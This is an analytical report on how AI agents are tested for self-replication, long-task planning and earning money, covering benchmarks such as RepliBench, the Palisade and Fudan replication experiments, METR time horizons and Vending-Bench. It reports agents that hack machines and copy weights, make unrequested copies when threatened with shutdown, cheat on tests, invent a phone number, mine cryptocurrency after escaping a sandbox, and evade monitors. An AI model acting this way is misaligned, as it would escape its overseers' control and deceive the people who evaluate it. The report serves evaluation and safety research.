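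The assumption that attempts are independent can also fail. A model that misreads the instructions may misread them the same way in all ten attempts, in which case evaluators learn little more than they would from one.

### Later component scores

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave results for only 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time. The report usually averages the success rate over ten repeats of each task. A 60 per cent average is a much stronger result than a pass@10 of 60 per cent, because pass@10 counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds.

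The models were still better at obtaining computing power and money, the early stages, than at installing copies and keeping access to them. Their general ability to work unaided had also grown. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 per cent. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate was doubling roughly every eight months.

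These scores may overstate what the models could do outside the test because the tasks are simplified. But AISI also warns that the scores may be too low, because it often cannot train a model further for the test, does not give models as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build a special scaffold. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

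There seem to be no newer RepliBench scores. None of the posts AISI had listed by 26 October 2026 announces any, so the latest public results describe models from the summer of 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may no longer have the weaknesses found in 2025.

*SOCK*, the September 2025 benchmark that grades replication and persistence on separate scales, is much smaller. Eight models each tried five tasks, and they passed 26 of the 40 attempts. The hardest tasks involved copying the agent's program to a neighbouring container (an isolated compartment on the same computer) and scheduling a program to restart. *SOCK* does not test obtaining money and computing power, which the researchers found too complex to simulate.

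The results are mainly interesting as a warning about combined scores. *SOCK*'s overall score rewards speed, a low profile and low use of computing resources as well as success, and a very poor result on one task drags down the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks and scored 7.58 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and scored 52.76. Someone who saw only the overall scores would conclude that Claude was much better at replicating, even though it failed most of the tasks. A developer deciding whether a model has an ability should look first at which tasks it passed.

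### From single steps to a whole chain

Suppose replication takes five independent steps, and a model gets one try at each with an 80 per cent chance of success. It would complete all five only about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), despite doing well on each step.

Retries greatly increase the agent's chance of finishing. If it can repeat each failed step once, its chance of passing each step rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and its chance of finishing all five steps rises to 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent. If it can only start again from the beginning, ten independent runs still give it a 98 per cent chance of finishing at least once.

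Retries help only an agent that notices its mistake and tries something different. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in hacking challenges that tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they failed to debug their work or change strategy after an error. For agents like these, 33 per cent is a more accurate estimate than 82 per cent.

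The steps may also share causes of failure. If one run in five starts with a faulty network connection that ruins every step, and nothing else goes wrong, each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and so does the whole chain. Alternatively, the agent might manage any four steps but always run out of room in its *context* (the limited amount of text it can take into account at once) before it finishes a fifth. If it misses each step equally often across runs, each step again succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, but the agent never completes the chain. The five component scores are therefore compatible with any end-to-end success rate from 0 to 80 per cent, and the 33 per cent figure assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently.

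Component tests also give the agent a clean start at each step. In a real chain, it would have to work with whatever it left behind at the previous step, including half-installed software and a context full of old error messages. This is a reason to run some end-to-end tests, even crude ones.

### End-to-end tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that agents built on two *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, had copied themselves without human help. One did so in five trials out of ten and the other in nine. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 models, again with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best two each succeeded in seven trials, and a model small enough to run on a decent personal computer succeeded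 in three.

A trial counted as a success if a separate copy, with its own weights and scaffold, was running at the end and answered a message. The agents had to work out the procedure and install some software that the researchers had deliberately left out. But the instructions included the login details for the target, which was another container on the same physical server.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that much more capable models could do only a few of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies had not elicited their models' full capabilities. This is plausible, since the Fudan scaffold made the model plan three steps ahead and list what it still lacked. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the better result came from a better scaffold and how much from easier tasks.

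The more serious objection is that copying itself onto equipment someone else pays for is much easier for a model than surviving outside the experiment. *SOCK* makes a similar criticism, that such experiments often leave out persistence and practical constraints such as the cost of computing power. Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 definition also requires an agent to make money and buy computing power with it. The Fudan copies didn't have to pay for anything or hide from anyone, and the researchers deleted them after each trial. The experiments are good evidence that models could copy themselves by 2024, but they provide very little evidence about whether models could fund themselves, avoid detection or persist.

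*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, adds a form of resource acquisition, because the agent had to break into a second computer before it could put a copy there. The researchers also ran the same test on successive versions of Claude and GPT. These agents had no access to their own weights, so instead of copying themselves they installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

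For three versions of Claude Opus, the number of runs that reached each stage was as follows, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model | Runs | Took full control of target | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 (6%) |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 (16%) |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 (81%) |

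The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months is too large to be due to chance. With samples of this size, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and from 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. The whole improvement was in moving a very large set of files and getting them to run, because Opus 4 already managed the break-in every time. All three models would have scored the same on a component test of hacking these targets, so that test would have missed the change.

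Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, a success rate of 33 per cent when it did not refuse and 15 per cent over all runs. The 33 per cent rate is the right one for judging what the model can do, especially if someone might find a way around its refusals, while 15 per cent is closer to what a person would get just by asking.

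Open-weight models, which can copy themselves in the full sense, were not far behind. A version of Qwen that runs on a single specialised chip matched GPT-5.4's 33 per cent. In one demonstration, the researchers gave it a single instruction on a machine in Canada, and it spread to three more in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had rented all four machines and planted a different weakness in each of the three targets.

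The larger Qwen models failed most often after the break-in, when the first agent had to hand over to a second one that would do the copying. The researchers attribute the later failures mostly to agents running out of context and transfers taking too long, rather than to a lack of skill. If they are right, a better scaffold would raise the scores without any change in the model, so end-to-end tests can understate an ability just as component tests can.

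### The critics of the Palisade experiments

Security specialists objected mostly to the targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, who works in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks that Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes from the *Guardian*. He considered the results valuable but expected them to look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

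In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes the experiment as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion tasks. The article notes that the models replicated because the researchers told them to. The Qwen weights alone were about 119 gigabytes, and the article reports that experts expect transfers of such large files to attract attention on a monitored network.

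Palisade concedes much of this. Each target had a single, easily exploited weakness and no defensive layers, and kept login details where real systems rarely keep them. The instructions named the target, whereas an agent outside the test would have to find a vulnerable machine with the right chips. The researchers think this search is probably the main obstacle. They consider file size a smaller one, because large transfers are routine on the kind of network where such machines are found. They also note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to one security firm.

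The critics are right that nobody should read 81 per cent as the chance of success against a real company. Their objection weakens the comparison between models less, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 faced the same weakly defended target. The test doesn't show how either model would do against a defended one. Repeating it with ordinary monitoring switched on would help answer that, and would also show whether anyone noticed the transfer.

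### Replication that nobody asked for

In all these tests the researchers supplied the goal. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested what agents would do when replication was merely useful. The researchers put 21 models in charge of a service on a *cluster*, a group of computers managed as one, and ran ten trials of each scenario. In one scenario the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions did not mention replication. The researchers counted how often an agent made more copies than the job needed, and more than half of the models showed a marked tendency to do so.

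An agent's success at making copies did not reliably predict whether it would make too many. In the overload scenario, Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both added copies in every trial, but only Qwen made too many, and it did so every time. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show the same restraint when the service was under threat, making too many copies in nine trials out of ten.

The researchers also tried forbidding the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then added copies in two trials instead of nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped altogether, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still adding copies in all ten trials. When the researchers also told o4-mini that it would be shut down if it failed, it added copies in three trials. They take this as a sign that a threat to an agent's survival can override a prohibition, but that is only one more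 trial than without the threat.

It is also doubtful how much of this counts as self-replication. Adding copies of a busy service is ordinary administration, and a cautious human engineer might add a spare or two. The agents already had permission to use the cluster. The proprietary models ran on their developers' computers, so a new "copy" of Claude on the cluster did not contain Claude's weights. The study is better evidence that agents use more resources than they need, and sometimes ignore limits, than that they try to escape.

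AISI found little evidence of more deliberate attempts when it reviewed the subject in December 2025, and models in its tests had not yet tried to replicate spontaneously. The same month, according to Live Science, scientists linked with Alibaba described an experimental agent that had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. A benchmark that measured only replication would not have detected this, because the agent acquired resources without copying itself.

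### What component scores can rule out

AISI cautiously claims that, given its account of the threat, a model that cannot do all of RepliBench's component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own. This reasoning is sound, but only if replication requires the task the model fails. For example, an agent that can't pass an identity check will struggle to open a bank account or rent a server in the usual way. But the agents in the Palisade experiments never faced an identity check, because they took over someone else's machines. The fault tree treats buying and stealing computing power as alternatives, so to rule out that a model can obtain it, evaluators have to show that the model fails at both and consider routes missing from the tree.

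A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result would hold only for that model with that scaffold, and only if the model was not deliberately underperforming.

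A model that scores high on component tasks may still be unable to complete the whole chain, so high component scores establish less than low ones. At the end of 2025, the models AISI tested could increasingly complete the first stage of a simulated attack on a computer network, but seldom the second or third. By early May 2026, however, AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

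Component scores may be more useful for ranking models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models 29 tests of misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, reasoning that the danger requires all three. They then ran 400 simulated cases and counted how often each model both achieved a harmful goal and evaded a monitor. The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

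This is encouraging for component testing, but thirteen models is a small sample, and the researchers built the simulated cases from the same traits that their tests measure. When they compared individual models on individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Capability alone was also not enough to predict failure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to its greater ability to evade monitoring. RepliBench does not try to measure motive, so even a complete set of current scores would provide only part of what Huang and colleagues needed for their prediction.

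The public tests show few steps that the models of late 2026 clearly cannot complete. The most important exception may be stealing a closed model's own weights. RepliBench includes simplified versions of this task, and models did worse as the defences became more realistic. But the Fudan agents used open weights, and Claude and GPT copied Qwen's weights rather than their own. Nobody has published an end-to-end test in which a closed model has to get its own weights past its developer's security. A developer arguing that its model lacks the ability to replicate would need such a result.

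## Tests of long tasks and planning

Copying a program to another machine takes minutes, but a model that had to support itself would need to follow a plan for days or weeks, which component tests do not measure. The best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle is its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed this measure.

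### How METR measures a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation measures the length of each task by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, someone estimates its length. Most of the published horizons come from a suite of about 230 tasks, which range from one second to more than 20 hours.

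METR then runs the model in a scaffold, typically six to eight times per task, and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally it fits a curve to the results. The curve treats the chance of success as a logistic (S-shaped) function of the logarithm of the task's length, so every doubling in length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula, which with logarithms to base 2 is:

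chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and the slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance is one half. (METR's version uses natural logarithms, which rescales *β* but gives the same curve.) Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any reliability *p*:

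horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(0.693/*β*)

If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, halving the length multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The model would then complete an eight-hour task about 65 per cent of the time. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about 3.2 hours, and its 99 per cent horizon about 5 minutes.

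The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Even at the 50 per cent horizon, an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

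### When one mistake ends the plan

The drop from 16 hours to 5 minutes matters because some steps, such as showing a bank a forged identity card, may allow no second try. Suppose a plan has ten such steps that succeed or fail independently. The agent in the example would complete all ten about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10) if each were as hard as a 3.2-hour task, and about 90 per cent of the time if each were as hard as a 5-minute task.

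Evaluators should worry about much lower reliability when a failed attempt has little consequence. If many copies can try and only one needs to succeed, a 10 per cent chance each is enough. On the same curve, the 10 per cent horizon is about 200 hours, or five working weeks.

METR does not report 99 per cent horizons. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The logistic curve also fits badly for such short tasks, because models occasionally fail ones that should be trivial for them. METR tried capping the chance of success at 99.5 per cent. In the example, that cap would cut the 99 per cent horizon from about five minutes to about two and leave the 50 per cent horizon almost unchanged. The five-minute figure therefore illustrates how steeply reliability falls, but it is not a reliable prediction.

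Failures on easy tasks can distort the main estimate, the 50 per cent horizon. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, this estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The perfect scores made the fitted curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80 per cent horizon, to over two hours.

### The newest horizons

In early 2026, published time horizons began to exceed what the test tasks could reliably measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the estimates of how long those take humans are often guesses.

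A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models pass so much of it that their scores no longer distinguish them. METR enlarged its task suite in January with *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but by May it warned that any time-horizon measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so a handful of tasks determined the results at the top. When METR left out the tasks whose details were public, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of five research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the model was good at tasks of that type.

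With GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, cheating made the uncertainty worse. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

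| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | too far beyond the suite's range to be reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion was probably right, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will miss a model that departs from it.

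METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported overt misbehaviour such as cheating, because it thought OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to hide them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added tasks with much longer estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task AI can finish, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Some press accounts say that METR's original chart already showed a doubling every four months, but METR's March 2025 summary gives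 about seven. Over a year, horizons grow about tenfold if they double every 3.6 months and a little more than threefold if they double every seven, so a test suite that takes a year to build may be too easy by the time it is ready.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

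The same proportional increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not always reflect the same gain in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer who sets a capability threshold at a particular time horizon would need to know where on the scale it falls.

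### Recovering from setbacks

Passing every task in METR's suite would show that a model can carry out work someone else has specified. An agent pursuing its own plan would also have to choose its goals, change the plan when something goes wrong, and cope with people trying to stop it. METR's tasks supply the goal, and nobody tries to stop the model. They do require some replanning, because a typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. But a pass or fail at the end does not show whether the agent recovered from a bad mistake or never made one.

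Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, directly measured how well agents recover from setbacks. Each of seven models attempted 36 tasks in AI research and engineering three times, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. The 756 runs cost about $100,000. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 against a deliberately poor starting version and an expert's solution. It also scored intermediate versions, so the researchers could see when an agent had made its work worse and what it did next.

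The "feedback control" score combines how much of its best result an agent kept until the end with how fully and quickly it repaired setbacks. Models averaged between 0.77 and 0.93, but in a run without a setback, the score reflects only what the agent kept. On recovery alone, models earned between 32 and 71 per cent of the available credit. The model with the lowest recovery figure had kept almost 99 per cent of its best results, though it went through so few rounds per run that the estimate is uncertain. Anyone judging whether an agent can rescue a failing plan should look at recovery separately.

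Li and colleagues also compared reliability with peak performance. The strongest model beat the weakest by 0.237 on the average of three attempts, but by only 0.122 on the best of three. Weaker models could often get close to a strong result, but did so less consistently. The best-of-three figure matters more when someone can pick out the good attempt, as a program did in this study. An agent trying to make money could likewise try three schemes and keep the one that paid, but an agent trying to stay hidden can't discard the attempts that were noticed.

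Some of the planning may also come from the scaffold. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tested whether agents could improve on published machine-learning results, starting from the original researchers' often untidy code. In a simple scaffold, GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4 per cent of runs, compared with 24.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In a scaffold that explores several solutions, backtracks and analyses failures, GPT-5 reached 33.9 per cent. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's large improvement is a reason to distrust a low planning score from a simple scaffold.

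### Choosing what to do

Few tests require a model to decide what is worth doing, though METR's November update came closer than most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has quickly improved models' coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

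Only three of the 252 best agent solutions in Li and colleagues' study counted as novel, and the strongest mostly adapted or combined known techniques. This is less reassuring about resource acquisition than about research, because an agent doesn't need a new idea to get money or a server. It can also easily check whether a payment arrived or a server started, so much of resource acquisition resembles the checkable tasks on which models have improved fastest.

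### Long tasks in the real world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks both overstate and understate what models can do. Benchmarks overstate it because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and because they leave out much of the mess of real work. They understate it when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA, or when a limited budget leaves it too little time or computing power.

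Their alternative, the *open-world evaluation*, gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge the result mainly by reading the record of the run. Examples include building a C compiler, which cost about $20,000, and trials in which agents run a business.

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It had to write the program, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and take the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on writing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also changed its approach, unprompted, to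 reduce its costs.

It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The researchers found this by reading the logs, but logs of long runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and they acknowledge that any review may miss something.

A single long run is hard to reproduce. Another team may intervene at different points, the websites may change, and a year later the agent may find a solution online. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and say that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models. They consider the trade-off worthwhile because standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic.

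In tests for a dangerous ability, running a task only once makes a failure harder to interpret than a success. One success proves that the agent can do the task at least sometimes, although its true success rate could be as low as 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. One failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95 per cent. A single run of an open-world evaluation can therefore reveal a dangerous ability, but ruling one out would take many more runs than most evaluators could afford.

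Data from everyday work suggest that benchmarks overstate models' time horizons more than they understate them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale, which Naam extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. At 80 per cent success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

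A gap that large is hard to dismiss, but some of it may not reflect a difference in ability. Suppose 15 per cent of the jobs that people give a model at work are impossible or too vague to complete. To succeed 80 per cent of the time overall, the model would have to complete 94 per cent of the others. For the model with a 16-hour horizon, that would cut the 80 per cent horizon from 3.2 hours to about 40 minutes, even though the model's ability was the same.

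Horizons also vary with the kind of work. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' horizons are one to two orders of magnitude shorter when they operate a computer by sight than when they work with text. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on text might then manage only 10 to 100 minutes of clicking through web pages, which is how people usually open accounts. But METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, based on early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs.

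### Acting against opposition

None of these long tasks involves someone who is trying to stop the agent. Apple's reviewers could reject the app, but they were not looking for an agent that was secretly pursuing another goal. Opposition makes planning harder because the agent gets poor feedback. It can see that a payment has arrived, but not that a bank has begun to investigate, so it may not learn of its mistake in time to change its plan.

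Two models with the same time horizon could pose quite different risks if one works faster. A time horizon does not measure how long a model takes by the clock, but a model that finishes a covert project sooner gives an overseer less time to notice it. Suppose an overseer has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the project in each hour that it runs. A 40-hour project would escape notice about 45 per cent of the time. An agent that did the same work five times as fast would need only eight hours and would escape notice about 85 per cent of the time.

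In January 2026, METR described a prototype test in which an agent tries to carry out a side task without alerting a monitor. The test measures both how well the monitor catches agents and how well agents evade it. A time horizon measured without a monitor can't be used to estimate how long a model could keep a plan going before someone noticed.

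## Trials in which agents run a business or earn money

An agent that had to support itself would deal with suppliers, customers and competitors as well as banks. Several groups have tried to measure how well agents do this by having them earn money. A component test might check whether an agent can send a payment. In these trials, the agent must also have money left afterwards, and a bad purchase leaves it with less to spend later. The people it deals with may haggle, complain or cheat.

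### A simulated vending machine

The best-known trial is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which agents run a simulated vending machine. It comes from Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses. Each step is easy, but the early agents often did worse as the simulation went on. Backlund and Petersson noted that the work involves acquiring capital and managing resources, abilities that could also be used for harm.

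*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version from Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent can search the internet for suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, and keep notes and reminders. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if the agent misses this fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

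GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance in September 2026, at $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Claude Opus 5 $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the best model's result. The top models work steadily all year, so losing track of the task no longer seems to be why they fall short, but they could still buy and price much better.

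In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 competed in four games, and all three ended with less than they had made alone. GPT-6 Sol's average fell by 27 per cent, to $10,530, though it won three of the games. An agent's income therefore depends partly on its competitors, which a test of a single skill would not show.

Newer simulations cover online shops and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents run vending operations at several sites, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some newer benchmarks therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions. This matters for safety because an agent can reach the same balance by stocking popular snacks or by cheating its suppliers.

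### Real shops and real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. The experiment was free-form and had no pass mark.

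Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money in this first phase, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the agents running its own machines had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money, and one offered credit on terms that amounted to a very bad loan.

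Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase, which used newer models, software for keeping customer records, and more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Because Anthropic kept changing the set-up, the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated a similar machine there into giving away its entire stock.

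Andon Labs has since let agents run larger premises. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a promising start in May for a Stockholm café where an agent had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. The San Francisco store was losing money in September, according to the report that Slashdot summarises. With only one café and one store, it is hard to tell how much the results reflect the agent's skill rather than the location and the novelty.

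Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, is a more systematic trial. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses that they came up with themselves. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and that the agent could start sub-agents. Humans could not help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

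All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Total sales, five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first on profit, although it sold nothing, because it spent only about $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have ranked higher. Profit over three days is a poor measure of ability, because a new business pays for advertising before it has customers. Fable's 11 sales are better evidence that a model can find strangers willing to pay. Few human founders would be in profit after three days either, so the losses don't show that these models would still be losing money after a year.

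### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether an agent can do work worth paying for, but not whether it can find customers. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project was worth about $633, but half were worth $200 or less. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

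The agent gets the client's brief and files but no money to invest. Human judges compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index launched in 2025. By October 2026 the Scale Labs leaderboard listed Opus 5.5 at 21.25 per cent, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 and Fable 5.1 at 17.92. The top two scores differ by one project out of 240.

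Some of the increase came from better elicitation. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its work. The limit on model costs had risen from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The study also found that agents were no less successful on projects that take humans longer. An evaluator therefore couldn't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to predict which freelance jobs an agent could do.

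Automation rates are easier to interpret alongside costs. Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent in July. If it were equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, it would earn an average of $100 per attempt, and would lose money if it regularly spent its full $150 budget. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3 per cent, would earn about $53 per attempt and roughly break even if it spent its full $50 budget, despite succeeding about half as often.

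The index excludes projects that need direct contact with the client. Real freelancers have to win each job first, and one whose clients rejected four out of five jobs would soon have trouble getting more. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that a high score on this or similar benchmarks doesn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

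### Simulated theft

Anthropic's SCONE-bench tests whether agents can steal money by exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Anthropic scores agents by the dollar value of the funds they take in simulation.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*, the benchmark contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Models from late 2025 took up to $4.6 million in simulated funds. Agents also examined 2,849 newer contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 took $3,694 in simulated funds, and its API fees were an estimated $3,476.

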